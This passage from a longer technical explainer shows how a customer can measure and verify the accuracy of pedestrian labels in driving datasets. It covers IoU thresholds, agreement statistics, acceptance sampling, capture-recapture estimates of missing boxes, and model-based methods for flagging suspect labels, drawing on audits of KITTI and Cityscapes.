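Suppose the supplier in the hypothetical purchase reports 95 per cent accuracy for a batch of 1,000 frames containing 30,000 boxes, 2,000 of them around pedestrians.

| Unit the supplier counts | What 95% would mean for the batch |
|---|---|
| Box | 1,500 boxes are wrong, possibly including three quarters of the pedestrian boxes |
| Frame | 950 frames contain no error, so there may be as few as 50 wrong boxes |
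| Attribute | With five attributes per box and independent errors, only 77% of boxes have all five right |

If each frame has 30 boxes and 5 per cent of all boxes are wrong at random, only about 21 per cent of frames are free of errors. A supplier therefore has to label far more accurately to score 95 per cent by frame than by box. If the checkers look only at the boxes in the file, the figure excludes every object without a box, so a batch with 500 unlabelled pedestrians could still score 100 per cent.

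Whether a label counts as wrong also depends on whose answer the supplier treats as right. The supplier might compare the labels with those of an expert who drew every box from scratch, with the majority answer from several annotators, or with the opinion of a reviewer who saw the finished box and accepted it. Using a reviewer is usually the cheapest and most lenient of these methods.

The figure can also depend on when the supplier measures it. Suppose reviewers check 100 random frames with 3,000 boxes, find 300 errors and correct them. The other 900 frames probably contain about 2,700 errors. The supplier could report 90 per cent (the sample before correction), 91 per cent (the whole batch afterwards) or 100 per cent (the sample afterwards). If the supplier had sampled only daytime recordings or its best team's work, none of these figures would apply to the rest of the delivery.

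### Overlap, precision and recall

To score boxes, a program has to decide which delivered box belongs to which reference box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The earlier figures for a two-pixel offset were IoU values, 90 per cent for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 60 per cent for one eight pixels wide. The program counts a match if the classes agree and the IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

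Precision is the share of delivered boxes that match a reference box. It falls when annotators mistake litter bins for pedestrians. Recall is the share of reference boxes that match a delivered box. It falls when annotators overlook pedestrians. The next table uses invented figures for a batch with 2,000 pedestrians in the reference labels and 1,960 delivered pedestrian boxes.

| IoU threshold | Matches | Precision | Recall |
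|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 96.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.7 | 1,760 | 89.8% | 88.0% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 51.0% | 50.0% |

The labels are the same in every row, so the supplier could truthfully report anything from 50 to 97 per cent.

No single IoU threshold suits every pedestrian. Anna's box in the earlier example covered only the visible part of a person behind a van. Its IoU with a box around the whole person is 0.58, so it counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, even though estimating distance from its bottom edge would place the person 30 metres away instead of 14.6. At a threshold of 0.7, a box two pixels off on a distant pedestrian eight pixels wide counts as an error, although it may do little harm. If the brake uses the bottom edge to estimate distance, the supplier should therefore report the error at that edge separately.

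The rules about which objects count can matter even more than the threshold. Penquitt and colleagues give three figures for objects missing from KITTI's original labels. Three experts checked 600 images and found that 41.5 per cent of all visible objects had no label. When the researchers compared the original labels with their own new ones, the missing boxes came to 57.4 per cent of the number of original labels. When they applied the stricter size and probability limits from their earlier study of pedestrians, the figure fell to 2.4 per cent. A customer can compare two suppliers' "missing rates" only if both suppliers state which objects they counted and how they calculated the percentage.

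### Agreement and chance

Often nobody has reference labels, so the supplier reports how often its annotators agree with each other, for example when two of them independently judge whether each of 1,000 pedestrians is relevant to braking.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: relevant** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **A: not relevant** | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

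The two annotators agree on 960 of 1,000 pedestrians, or 96 per cent. But most pedestrians are not relevant, so two people would often agree even if they answered at random. Each annotator labels 6 per cent of the pedestrians "relevant". If both answered at random at that rate, they would both say "relevant" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36 per cent of cases and "not relevant" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36 per cent, giving a chance agreement of 88.7 per cent.

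Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the annotators have closed. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.96 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.65.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If B had answered "not relevant" a thousand times without looking, the two annotators would still have agreed on 94 per cent of pedestrians, but kappa would be 0. The table also shows that, despite agreeing on 96 per cent of pedestrians overall, they agreed on only half of the 80 that at least one of them considered relevant.

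Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so its values are hard to compare between datasets. If half of the pedestrians had been relevant and the annotators had again disagreed on 40, agreement would still be 96 per cent but kappa would be 0.92.

How high kappa should be is also unclear. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) lists several published scales and calls their boundaries arbitrary. One scale describes values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. Another, for a related measure, treats labels below 0.667 as unreliable. Both measures come to 0.65 in this example, so a supplier can choose the scale that sounds better.

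Some people also mistake kappa for percentage agreement. Saeeda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.8 between the two researchers who coded their interviews and equate it with 80 per cent agreement. The two figures would match only if chance agreement were zero.

The related measure is Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

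*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Cohen's kappa works when two annotators have each put every item into a category. A supplier needs Krippendorff's alpha, or a similar measure, if more than two people labelled the items, if each person labelled only some of them, or if the answers are ordered or numerical. Labels for how much of a person is hidden are ordered, for example, because "a quarter" is closer to "half" than to "completely".

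### Agreement on boxes

Annotators who draw boxes do not start from a shared list of objects, so a program has to create one before it can calculate agreement. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, describe a method with three steps:

1. The program compares the boxes that different annotators drew in the same image. It discards pairs with too little overlap and matches the rest, giving preference to pairs with the same class.
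2. It makes a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each object. If an annotator was supposed to label the image but drew no box for an object, the program enters "no object", which counts as disagreement.
3. It calculates alpha from the classes in this table, then averages the results over all images.

The matching threshold affects this result too. Under the vague scooter rule, Anna drew a "pedestrian" box, Ben drew a "cyclist" box and Chloe drew nothing. Anna's and Ben's boxes have an IoU of 0.47. With a threshold of 0.4, they count as one object in the table, with the entries "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "no object", but with a threshold of 0.5, they count as two objects, each marked by only one person. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst set the threshold by comparing boxes that people drew in the same image with boxes from different images, which overlap only by chance.

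An earlier method, in *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019), calculated agreement pixel by pixel, which can hide disagreements in driving data. If one annotator draws a single box around two people standing close together and another draws two boxes, nearly all the pixels agree. Large objects also dominate the result, since a nearby truck may cover several hundred times as many pixels as a distant pedestrian. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) found alpha hard to interpret for labels such as boxes and proposed other measures. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst think that matching the boxes first makes alpha usable. A customer needs to know the method and threshold behind a figure, but doesn't have to settle this dispute.

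Even a correctly calculated agreement score does not show that the labels are right. If every annotator takes "pedestrian" to mean someone on foot, they will agree perfectly on leaving out wheelchair users. In Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst's simulations, groups of six annotators split five to one between two conventions scored higher than groups split evenly. A five-to-one group would score just as high if the one dissenter were the only annotator who had understood the instructions.

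The number of annotators also affects agreement, but the evidence conflicts on the direction. In the simulations, agreement rose as the number of annotators grew from 2 to 18. Klie and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which agreement was lower when more annotators labelled each item, because a few people often do not use the whole range of possible answers.

### How a supplier checks its own work

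Suppliers combine several kinds of check, which find different errors.

| Check | What happens | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Gold tasks | Annotators receive items with known answers among their ordinary work | People who are careless or have misunderstood a rule |
| Double labelling | Two people label the same frame without seeing each other's labels | Slips, and rules that people read differently |
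| Consensus | The supplier merges several people's labels, by vote or discussion | Slips that only a minority makes |
| Layered review | A reviewer corrects the first labels, and a more senior person may check them again | Visible mistakes in existing labels |

Gold tasks work only if annotators cannot recognise them. Suppose a tool inserts one gold frame for every twenty ordinary ones, and an annotator finishes 400 ordinary frames a day. A pool of 100 gold frames will start repeating after five days. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that workers have spotted and flagged repeated gold questions. Workers who recognise the gold frames can label those carefully and rush the others.

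Gold frames may also be too easy. In an experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues, crowd workers drew boxes around faces in photographs showing up to 14 people. Their accuracy and recall fell consistently as the number of faces rose. If a supplier tests its annotators on frames with ten objects, the score will probably overstate their accuracy on frames with thirty. The "known" answers can also be wrong. If the expert who made them also misread "pedestrian", annotators who label wheelchair users correctly will lose marks.

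The same experiment suggests that gold tasks can also train annotators. The researchers tried bonuses, higher pay for crowded images and different ways of dividing the work, but accuracy improved only when workers saw their mistakes on gold tasks as they worked. The best version raised box accuracy by about 7 per cent. Annotators have seen the answers to these training frames, so the supplier needs to use different frames to measure accuracy.

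Double labelling is informative only if the two sets of labels are independent. *DRespNeT* (2025), a dataset of drone images for earthquake rescue, has a high kappa of 0.93, but one person drew all the outlines and then checked a random 10 per cent of the finished frames. The kappa compares that person's first and second passes, so it shows that the person was consistent but not whether anyone else would have drawn the same outlines. Readers can judge this only because the dataset's paper explains the procedure. Pre-labels also weaken independence. Beck and colleagues cite research in which errors were more systematic when annotators corrected pre-labels than when they worked without them.

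Suppliers may also send back work on which annotators disagree. For *Miti360* (2026), a dataset of tree images, the team rejected tasks if the annotators' labels overlapped by less than 80 per cent. Such a rule can catch careless work, but agreement measured after the rework is weak evidence of quality, because the rule has removed the low values. The 80 per cent threshold would also be too strict for the small boxes around distant pedestrians.

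Voting helps when people make independent mistakes. If each of three annotators is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If all three follow the same wrong rule, the majority is wrong too. For their new KITTI labels, Penquitt and colleagues asked annotators to mark every object in three rounds, then asked at least eleven people to classify each marked object. The new labels still missed 11.6 per cent of visible objects, because voting could not recover objects that nobody had marked. The voters also saw a proposed class, which made them more likely to choose it in some of the everyday photographs, but the effect was weak or absent on KITTI.

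Reviewers face a similar problem because they see the first answer. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, followed 74,128 labels of building damage in aerial images through two rounds of review. After a single reviewer had approved the labels, a committee still changed 6.85 per cent of those on drone images, 14.05 per cent on images from crewed aircraft and 20.86 per cent on satellite images. The committee kept 83 per cent of the changes that reviewers had made to labels on aircraft images. Most of the labels it changed were ones the reviewers had not changed.

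The percentages do not apply directly to driving data. Most annotators were school students with about seven minutes of instruction, and the committee's decision was not independently verified. But reviewers who correct boxes in a driving frame may also be more likely to overlook an error than to introduce one. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) adds that reviewers quickly form an opinion of each annotator and may miss mistakes by someone they consider good. The supplier can reduce this risk by hiding annotators' names and having reviewers label some frames from scratch before they see the annotators' labels.

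### What dataset makers report

Little public evidence shows how commercial suppliers check driving data, so the best figures come from published research datasets. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those whose data people had made or checked, 52 per cent reported some measure of agreement, 18 per cent an error rate and 9 per cent the use of gold tasks. A third mentioned no way of estimating quality. They rated quality management as subpar in about 30 per cent of cases.

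Many of the reported figures were hard to interpret. About half of the papers that reported agreement gave the value without comment, and some called values below 0.3 "reasonable". The median error check covered 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. None gave a confidence interval (a range showing how far chance could have shifted the figure) for agreement.

These results come from academic text datasets, and a company with a safety-critical customer may do better. Some dataset makers may also have run checks they did not report. But the sample favoured popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues think their figures are optimistic. Only one person classified the papers, so the researchers could not calculate agreement for their own study.

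Klie and colleagues argue for larger samples, using the example of TACRED, a dataset of relationships mentioned in text. Its makers inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7 per cent were wrong. Other researchers later checked every item and found that 23.9 per cent were wrong. But a random sample of 300 would almost never be 17 percentage points off by chance, so the two teams probably also differed in what they counted as an error, or the sample was not representative.

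Newer audits that relabel the data suggest that quality varies widely between datasets. Penquitt and colleagues' experts found that Cityscapes' original labels missed 11.1 per cent of visible objects, about a quarter of the rate for KITTI. Manzini and colleagues reviewed twelve datasets of building damage and found no standard approach to checking labels. Experts checked a random 4 per cent of the labels in one dataset and all of them in another.

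*LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, is an example of fuller reporting. The paper reports 46,700 human judgments, 15 per cent of them labelled twice independently, and a random audit of 5,604 labels in which 3.34 per cent were corrected. It also reports that the corrections did not change the ranking of the systems tested. This is enough detail for a reader to check the figures against each other. If the audit sample was representative, about 1,560 of the judgments were wrong at first. The makers changed 1.3 per cent of all the judgments, or about 610, so roughly 950 errors probably remain.

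### What has to come with a figure

The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026), from Japan's government AI safety institute (Japan AISI), recommends simpler quality indicators for outside users than for a company's own managers, and compares them to the efficiency label on a home appliance. Such indicators may work for data that circulate widely, but the Tier-1 in the invented purchase needs more evidence than a shopper does, because it has to justify a brake with the data labels it buys. The guidebook itself calls for particular care with origin, representativeness and auditability in high-risk uses.

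*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a short set of questions about quality assurance, including whether experts, non-experts, machines or nobody carried it out. The Tier-1 needs to know this and several other things, and the table shows how its provider could usefully report a recall of 95 per cent.

| Part of the report | What the provider might write |
|---|---|
| Definition | Recall for pedestrians at least 25 pixels high, at an IoU of 0.5 or more |
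| Reference | Two senior annotators labelled the frames without seeing the delivered boxes and settled their differences afterwards |
| Sample | 500 frames, drawn at random from all 100 batches after final correction, with 1,000 pedestrians |
| Result | 950 of 1,000 pedestrians found (95%) |
| Breakdown | By day 780 of 800 (97.5%), at night 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals of about 93 to 96% overall and 79 to 89% at night |
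| Raw results | Delivered and reference boxes for every checked frame, with batch, team and instruction version |

The breakdown shows that annotators missed 15 per cent of pedestrians at night, six times the daytime rate. The intervals treat each pedestrian as independent, but pedestrians in the same frame often share lighting and an annotator, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

With the raw results, the Tier-1 can recalculate recall at a stricter threshold or compare the provider's teams with the subcontractor's. It can also look for groups the provider did not list, such as people in wheelchairs.

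## How should the customer check a delivery itself?

The Tier-1 needs its own check even if the supplier hands over its raw results, because the supplier chose which frames were checked and who checked them. The Tier-1 cannot look at all 200,000 pedestrian boxes, so it has to judge the delivery from samples.

A program should go through the files first, because this takes almost no effort. It can find boxes outside the image, boxes with no height and frames without a label file. Practitioners told Saeeda and colleagues that unstable tools had corrupted box coordinates. They also blamed weak tolerances for faulty boxes, so the Tier-1 has to define what an error is before anyone counts errors. In the examples below, a pedestrian box is wrong if it contains no pedestrian or if one of its edges lies outside the tolerance in the instructions.

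### What a clean sample of 300 boxes shows

Suppose a checker examines 300 pedestrian boxes, each drawn at random from the whole delivery, and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of all the boxes were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A sample without errors would therefore be unlikely if the true error rate were 1 per cent, and even less likely if it were higher. Statisticians call this 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. For a sample of *n* boxes without errors, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

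Even after a clean sample, about 2,000 of the 200,000 pedestrian boxes in the delivery, or 1 per cent, could be wrong. To lower that bound to 0.1 per cent, or 200 boxes, the checker would have to check 3,000 boxes and find no errors.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend acceptance sampling, which lets the customer decide whether to accept a delivery without estimating its exact error rate. In their work, this required checking up to 50 per cent fewer items than estimating the error rate, with the same statistical guarantees.

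### How many errors to allow

An acceptance sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size and the largest number of errors in the sample that the customer will accept. The table shows how deliveries of different quality would fare under two plans that each sample 300 boxes.

| Share of boxes that are wrong | Wrong boxes among 200,000 | Chance of acceptance if no error is allowed | Chance of acceptance with up to 3 errors |
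|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 22% | 93% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| 2% | 4,000 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 3% | 6,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

The plan that allows no errors protects the customer well, but it would reject 78 per cent of deliveries with an error rate of 0.5 per cent. If both sides consider that rate good, the supplier would have to rework good labels most of the time and would probably raise its price. Allowing three errors would cut rejections of such deliveries to about 7 per cent, but the customer would then accept almost two thirds of deliveries with 2,000 wrong boxes.

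NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, calls the risk of rejecting a good delivery the producer's risk and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, advises the two sides to agree on the highest acceptable error rate and the highest rate the customer will tolerate in a single delivery. Its example sets the producer's risk at 5 per cent and the consumer's at 10 per cent. With those risks, a plan that allows three errors in 300 boxes can distinguish a delivery with 0.45 per cent errors from one with 2.2 per cent. Distinguishing 0.5 from 1 per cent would take about 2,480 boxes, with up to 18 errors allowed.

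The customer can save some work by checking in two steps. It could examine 150 boxes, accept the delivery if all are correct and reject it if four or more are wrong. If one to three are wrong, it would examine another 150 and accept the delivery if the total number of errors is no more than three. A delivery with 0.5 per cent errors would then need about 230 checks on average, and one with 3 per cent about 200. The chances of acceptance would hardly change.

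The sample should also come from labels made in the same way. Suppose a subcontractor labelled 30 per cent of the delivery, and 5 per cent of its boxes are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of the provider's. A single sample from the whole delivery would lead the customer to reject it about nine times out of ten, but might contain too few errors to show where they came from. If the customer sampled 300 boxes from each company, the subcontractor's work would almost certainly fail and the provider's would pass 65 per cent of the time.

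After a rejection, factories commonly inspect every item and replace the faulty ones. According to NIST's formulas, if every delivery had 1 per cent errors, inspectors would check an average of about 70,000 boxes per delivery under the plan that allows three errors. The average error rate after correction would be 0.65 per cent, the highest average for any incoming error rate. But this calculation assumes that inspectors find every fault.

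Checkers miss errors too. If they notice only 80 per cent of errors, the chance of accepting a delivery with 1 per cent errors rises from 65 to 78 per cent, and the chance of accepting one with 2 per cent errors rises from 15 to 29 per cent. The customer can test its checkers by mixing in boxes that contain deliberate errors, much as suppliers use gold tasks.

### Why 300 boxes from ten frames are not enough

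It is quicker to open ten frames and check all thirty boxes in each than to open 300 frames. But errors in the same frame tend to occur together, and a correlation coefficient describes how strongly. At 0, an error in one box says nothing about the others in the frame, and at 1, they are either all right or all wrong. With *m* boxes from each frame and a correlation of *ρ*, a sample of *n* boxes is worth only

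*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent boxes. For ten frames of thirty boxes and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 300 / 3.9, or about 77. If the checker finds no errors, the upper bound is 3.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. These ten frames would also contain only about twenty pedestrians.

The Tier-1 should therefore draw its 300 boxes from a list of all the pedestrian boxes, which will put nearly all 300 in different frames. Picking a frame first and then one pedestrian in it would give people in crowds too small a chance of being selected. Frames from the same drive can also resemble each other, so the sample should cover many drives.

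For the same reason, published error rates can look more certain than they are. Penquitt and colleagues report that their new KITTI labels missed 11.6 per cent of visible objects, plus or minus 0.8 points. That margin matches a calculation that treats all 5,908 objects as independent, although they came from 600 images. If misses in the same image had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 1.1 points.

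### Separate samples for rare cases

If every wheelchair user in the recordings had a box, a random sample of 300 pedestrian boxes would contain about four of them, which would prove very little even if all four were correct. The Tier-1 needs a separate sample of about 300 wheelchair users to obtain the same 1 per cent bound for them. It should also take separate samples of other groups that matter for braking, such as children or people at night. It can check every member of a very small group, such as the 50 people lying on the road in the earlier example.

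An average can hide large differences between classes. In KITTI, the new labels by Penquitt and colleagues contain 60 per cent more objects than the original ones, but the number of people labelled "person sitting" rose from 222 to 1,030. Some of them are in areas that KITTI's makers had left unlabelled on purpose. Even so, a customer who needed a detector for seated people would have learned little from the overall figure.

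The Tier-1 cannot use the delivered labels to find wheelchair users the labellers missed, because people without a box are not in the files. It could search the recordings with a model that matches images to a description such as "person in a wheelchair", then look at the results. This search will miss some people, probably those who are hard to see, so the error rate among those it finds may be too low. The Tier-1 could also stage some recordings. If it asks ten wheelchair users to cross a test road at dusk and mixes the frames into the ordinary work, it knows how many boxes should come back.

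The customer needs to weight error rates from separate samples by each group's share of the delivery before combining them. Suppose the checker finds 3 errors in 300 daytime boxes and 15 in 300 night-time boxes, and a fifth of all pedestrians in the delivery appear at night. Pooling the samples gives 18 errors in 600 boxes, or 3 per cent, but the weighted rate for the delivery is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per cent.

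### Estimating how many pedestrians have no box

Somebody has to search whole frames to find pedestrians who have no box, because the Tier-1 will not find them by checking delivered boxes, however many it checks. The delivery with the wheelchair problem could pass a check of its boxes with no errors.

A second team can do this without seeing the supplier's labels. Suppose that, in a sample of frames, the supplier has labelled 900 pedestrians, the second team labels 880, and 850 of these are the same people. The supplier has thus found 850 of the second team's 880 pedestrians, or 96.6 per cent. If it found the same share of all pedestrians, the total is

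900 × 880 / 850 ≈ 932.

The two teams have labelled 930 different people, so the estimate implies that there are about two more people whom neither team labelled. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals that they catch, mark and release. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) applies it to two inspectors who look for defects. The method requires the number that both inspectors found, so the Tier-1 has to keep both sets of boxes, not just the totals.

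The result depends on how a program decides that two boxes show the same person. If a strict overlap threshold makes it miss 20 of the 850 matches, the estimated total rises to 954 and the supplier's recall falls to 94.3 per cent. Somebody should look at the unmatched boxes before the Tier-1 blames the supplier for them.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes that pedestrians missed by one team are no harder than others for the second team to find. But both teams may overlook the same person in dark clothing behind a parked car. If 50 more people are hidden from both teams, there are 982 pedestrians and the supplier's recall is 92 per cent instead of 97. The customer could not detect this from the three counts. The estimate would also look precise, because chance alone would move it by only about three people either way.

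The assumption can be tested on KITTI and Cityscapes, because Penquitt and colleagues also checked how many objects were still missing after they added valid original boxes to their new labels. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| Visible objects without a label | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| In the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| In the new labels | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| In both, if the omissions were independent | 4.8% | 0.4% |
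| In the combined labels | 10.6% | 2.8% |

About twice as many objects were missing from the combined labels for KITTI as independent omissions would explain, and more than six times as many for Cityscapes. A small part of the gap arises because the researchers left out some original boxes when annotators could not agree on a class. Most of it probably comes from small and hidden objects that everyone finds difficult. A customer should therefore treat the two-team estimate as a lower limit for the number of missing pedestrians.

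It helps to estimate easy and difficult cases separately. Suppose there are 900 easily visible pedestrians, of whom each team finds 95 per cent, and 100 half-hidden ones, of whom each finds 40 per cent. A single estimate for everyone gives 967 pedestrians, while separate estimates for the two groups add up to the correct 1,000. Neither approach counts people whom both teams' instructions leave out. The second team should also work without pre-labels.

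### Error rates in public driving datasets

Audits of public datasets give the Tier-1 some idea of what it might find. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) compared the original labels with their new ones under two counting rules. The broad rule counts objects of any size with a probability of at least 50 per cent, and the narrow rule counts only objects of at least 40 pixels with a probability of at least 80 per cent. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

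| Error | KITTI, broad | KITTI, narrow | Cityscapes, broad | Cityscapes, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Badly placed box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Missing boxes are the most common error under the broad rule. Under the narrow rule, badly placed boxes outnumber missing ones in KITTI, so a customer may find that bad placement is the more common fault for large, clear objects. The figures for Cityscapes are low partly because annotators checking its training images saw the original boxes and were only asked to add missing ones.

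Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. When the team relabelled the Cityscapes validation images from scratch, the number of objects rose by only 2 per cent, but the number of bicycles rose by 59 per cent and the number of cars fell by 13 per cent. The number of cars fell because the team excluded uncertain ones, and some of the additional bicycles may have been part of a group label before.

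The headline error rate in the 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues also depends on which people are counted. The study reports that at least 18 per cent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, among people at least 25 pixels high and outside the "don't care" regions. With the study's stricter limit of 40 pixels, the share would be about 13 per cent.

Commercial labels have similar problems. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) report errors in 32 of 46 scenes from the ride-hailing company Lyft's public dataset, which a leading provider had labelled. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the recording car. Two of the researchers worked at Toyota Research Institute, which sent short recordings to annotation companies and had its own experts audit the labels.

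The Tier-1 can use physics to check 3D boxes, as Justo Miro and colleagues did when they looked for boxes that were misaligned with the lidar data. The boxes contained 18 to 30 per cent more lidar points after their program moved them. These figures are not typical averages, because they cover only objects moving at 3 metres per second or more, and the ten Argoverse 2 sequences were the fastest in the dataset. The check also needs a time stamp for every lidar point, which most public datasets do not provide, so a customer should make sure that its own recordings include them.

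### Using a model to find suspect labels

If 1 per cent of boxes are wrong, a checker has to look at about 100 random boxes to find one error. A model can shorten the search by flagging suspicious labels.

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) uses the loss, the measure of disagreement that guides a model's training, to find label errors. The method needs a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second chooses a class and adjusts the box.

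1. The detector goes through an image and proposes boxes. The program adds the supplier's boxes to the proposals, so that every label receives a score.
2. For each box, the program calculates how far the detector and the label disagree on whether there is an object, on its class and on its position.
3. It adds up the losses from both stages and sorts the boxes, with the largest disagreement at the top.
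4. People check the list from the top until their time runs out.

If a pedestrian has no label, the loss is high because the detector predicts with high confidence a pedestrian that is missing from the label file. A labelled box around empty pavement also gets a high loss, because the detector predicts with high confidence that nothing is there.

The researchers first tested this on daytime images from BDD100K, after corrupting a fifth of the labels. They deleted some boxes, moved others, changed classes and added boxes where there was no object. The method did better than the four alternatives they tried. But its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 57 to 36 when the detector had also learned from corrupted labels. A customer who trains the detector on the delivery it wants to check is in that position.

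They then looked for real errors by checking the 200 most suspicious boxes in each dataset by hand. In KITTI, 47.5 per cent of these pointed to an error, compared with 15.5 per cent in BDD100K. Most of the KITTI errors were boxes around objects that another vehicle had completely hidden for a few frames. The list contained no missing objects, although the researchers skipped the "don't care" regions. In images of car parts from ControlExpert, a company where two of the researchers worked, 97 per cent of the flags for missing labels were correct.

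The 200 boxes were the most suspicious ones, not a random sample, so none of these percentages is an error rate for the dataset. They also don't measure how many errors the method missed, which nobody knew at the time.

Penquitt and colleagues could measure this in 2025 because they had new KITTI labels to check the results against. They ran two detectors, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, on 1,497 images and combined each with three methods for finding label errors. The images contained 330 pedestrians at least 25 pixels high whose box was missing or badly placed. At most, the methods found 186 of them with YOLOX and 260 with Cascade R-CNN, missing 44 and 21 per cent. The earlier figure of up to 66 per cent includes smaller and less certain pedestrians. Penquitt and colleagues mainly blame the detectors, which had seen few small people in KITTI's original labels and therefore rarely predicted any.

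Their 2026 study repeated the test with all classes. The table shows what share of the label errors each method found and what share of its flags were correct.

| Method | KITTI: errors found | KITTI: correct flags | Cityscapes: errors found | Cityscapes: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every detection without a matching label | Nearly 100% | 2% | Nearly 100% | 2% |
| Check only the detections with the highest confidence | 62% | 57% | 44% | 28% |
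| Loss inspection | 25% | 21% | 41% | 19% |
| ObjectLab, which scores disagreements between predictions and labels | 34% | 41% | 39% | 24% |
| MetaDetect, in which a second model judges the predictions | 16% | 51% | 34% | 24% |

Sorting detections by confidence, the simplest way to rank them, worked better than the specialised methods. Loss inspection may have been at a disadvantage because it needed a different detector from the others. The researchers chose each method's cut-off using the correct answers, which customers would not have, so their results could be worse. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports that a model trained on artificial errors outperformed earlier methods, but the table does not include that model.

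Kang and colleagues use more than one frame to find missing labels. Their program learns from existing labels how large objects of each class usually are and how fast they move. It looks for objects that a model detects consistently over time but that have no human label. It ranks a truck with almost the same volume in successive frames and a plausible speed at the top of its list, and a box that jumps around at the bottom. The researchers searched a 15-second scene for every unlabelled object and found 24. The program's ten highest-ranked suggestions for each class included 18 of them. This was a small test, on a single scene that had already failed an audit.

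The program also found a motorcycle that both the annotators and Toyota's auditors had missed. It was close to the car but visible for less than a second. But the program discards objects that the model detects only once or twice, so it could miss a child who appears even more briefly.

All these methods depend on a model that recognises the object. Schubert and colleagues prove that wrong class labels should have a higher loss, but the proof assumes that errors are random. A detector trained on the delivery with the wheelchair problem would not flag the people missing from its labels, so the Tier-1 should prefer one trained on other data.

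The Tier-1 can therefore use flags to repair labels, but should base its decision to accept the delivery on random samples. After the supplier has corrected the flagged labels, the Tier-1 needs a new sample, because the old one no longer describes the delivery.

### When the supplier disagrees

Suppose the Tier-1's checker finds five errors in 300 boxes and rejects the delivery. The supplier objects that in two of the five boxes, the person is too blurred for anyone to tell where the feet are. If the supplier is right, only three errors remain and the delivery passes. With so few errors, whoever settles the disputed cases also decides whether the delivery passes.

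The customer's own checkers are sometimes wrong. The original Cityscapes validation labels contained 454 boxes that were missing from the new labels by Penquitt and colleagues. The researchers reviewed these boxes and found that 242 (53 per cent) belonged in the dataset, as did 594 of 849 such boxes (70 per cent) in KITTI. Relabelling KITTI also did not reduce the share of wrong classes, which experts found to be 3.4 per cent in the original labels and 3.5 per cent in the new ones, although at least eleven people had voted on each object. If a second team finds nobody in a supplier's box, the supplier may well be correct.

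The result of a check also depends on the rule for combining the checkers' opinions. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) examined detections in everyday photographs that counted as failures because they matched no label. Two people judged whether the model had found a real object. The share of valid detections among these failures was 63.5 per cent if both had to agree and 75.1 per cent if one was enough. The study's plan had not specified which rule to use. In the invented purchase, the two checkers might agree that two boxes are wrong, while six boxes draw an objection from at least one of them. The delivery would then pass if both had to agree and fail if one objection was enough.

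The Tier-1 and its provider should therefore settle the procedure before the first delivery. They could give disputed boxes to a third person whom both accept, along with the instructions that applied to the batch but without saying who holds which view. This person can choose between three answers:

- The label breaks the instructions, so it counts as an error.
- The instructions do not settle the case. The label does not count against the supplier, but the customer has to clarify the rule and may need to pay for relabelling.
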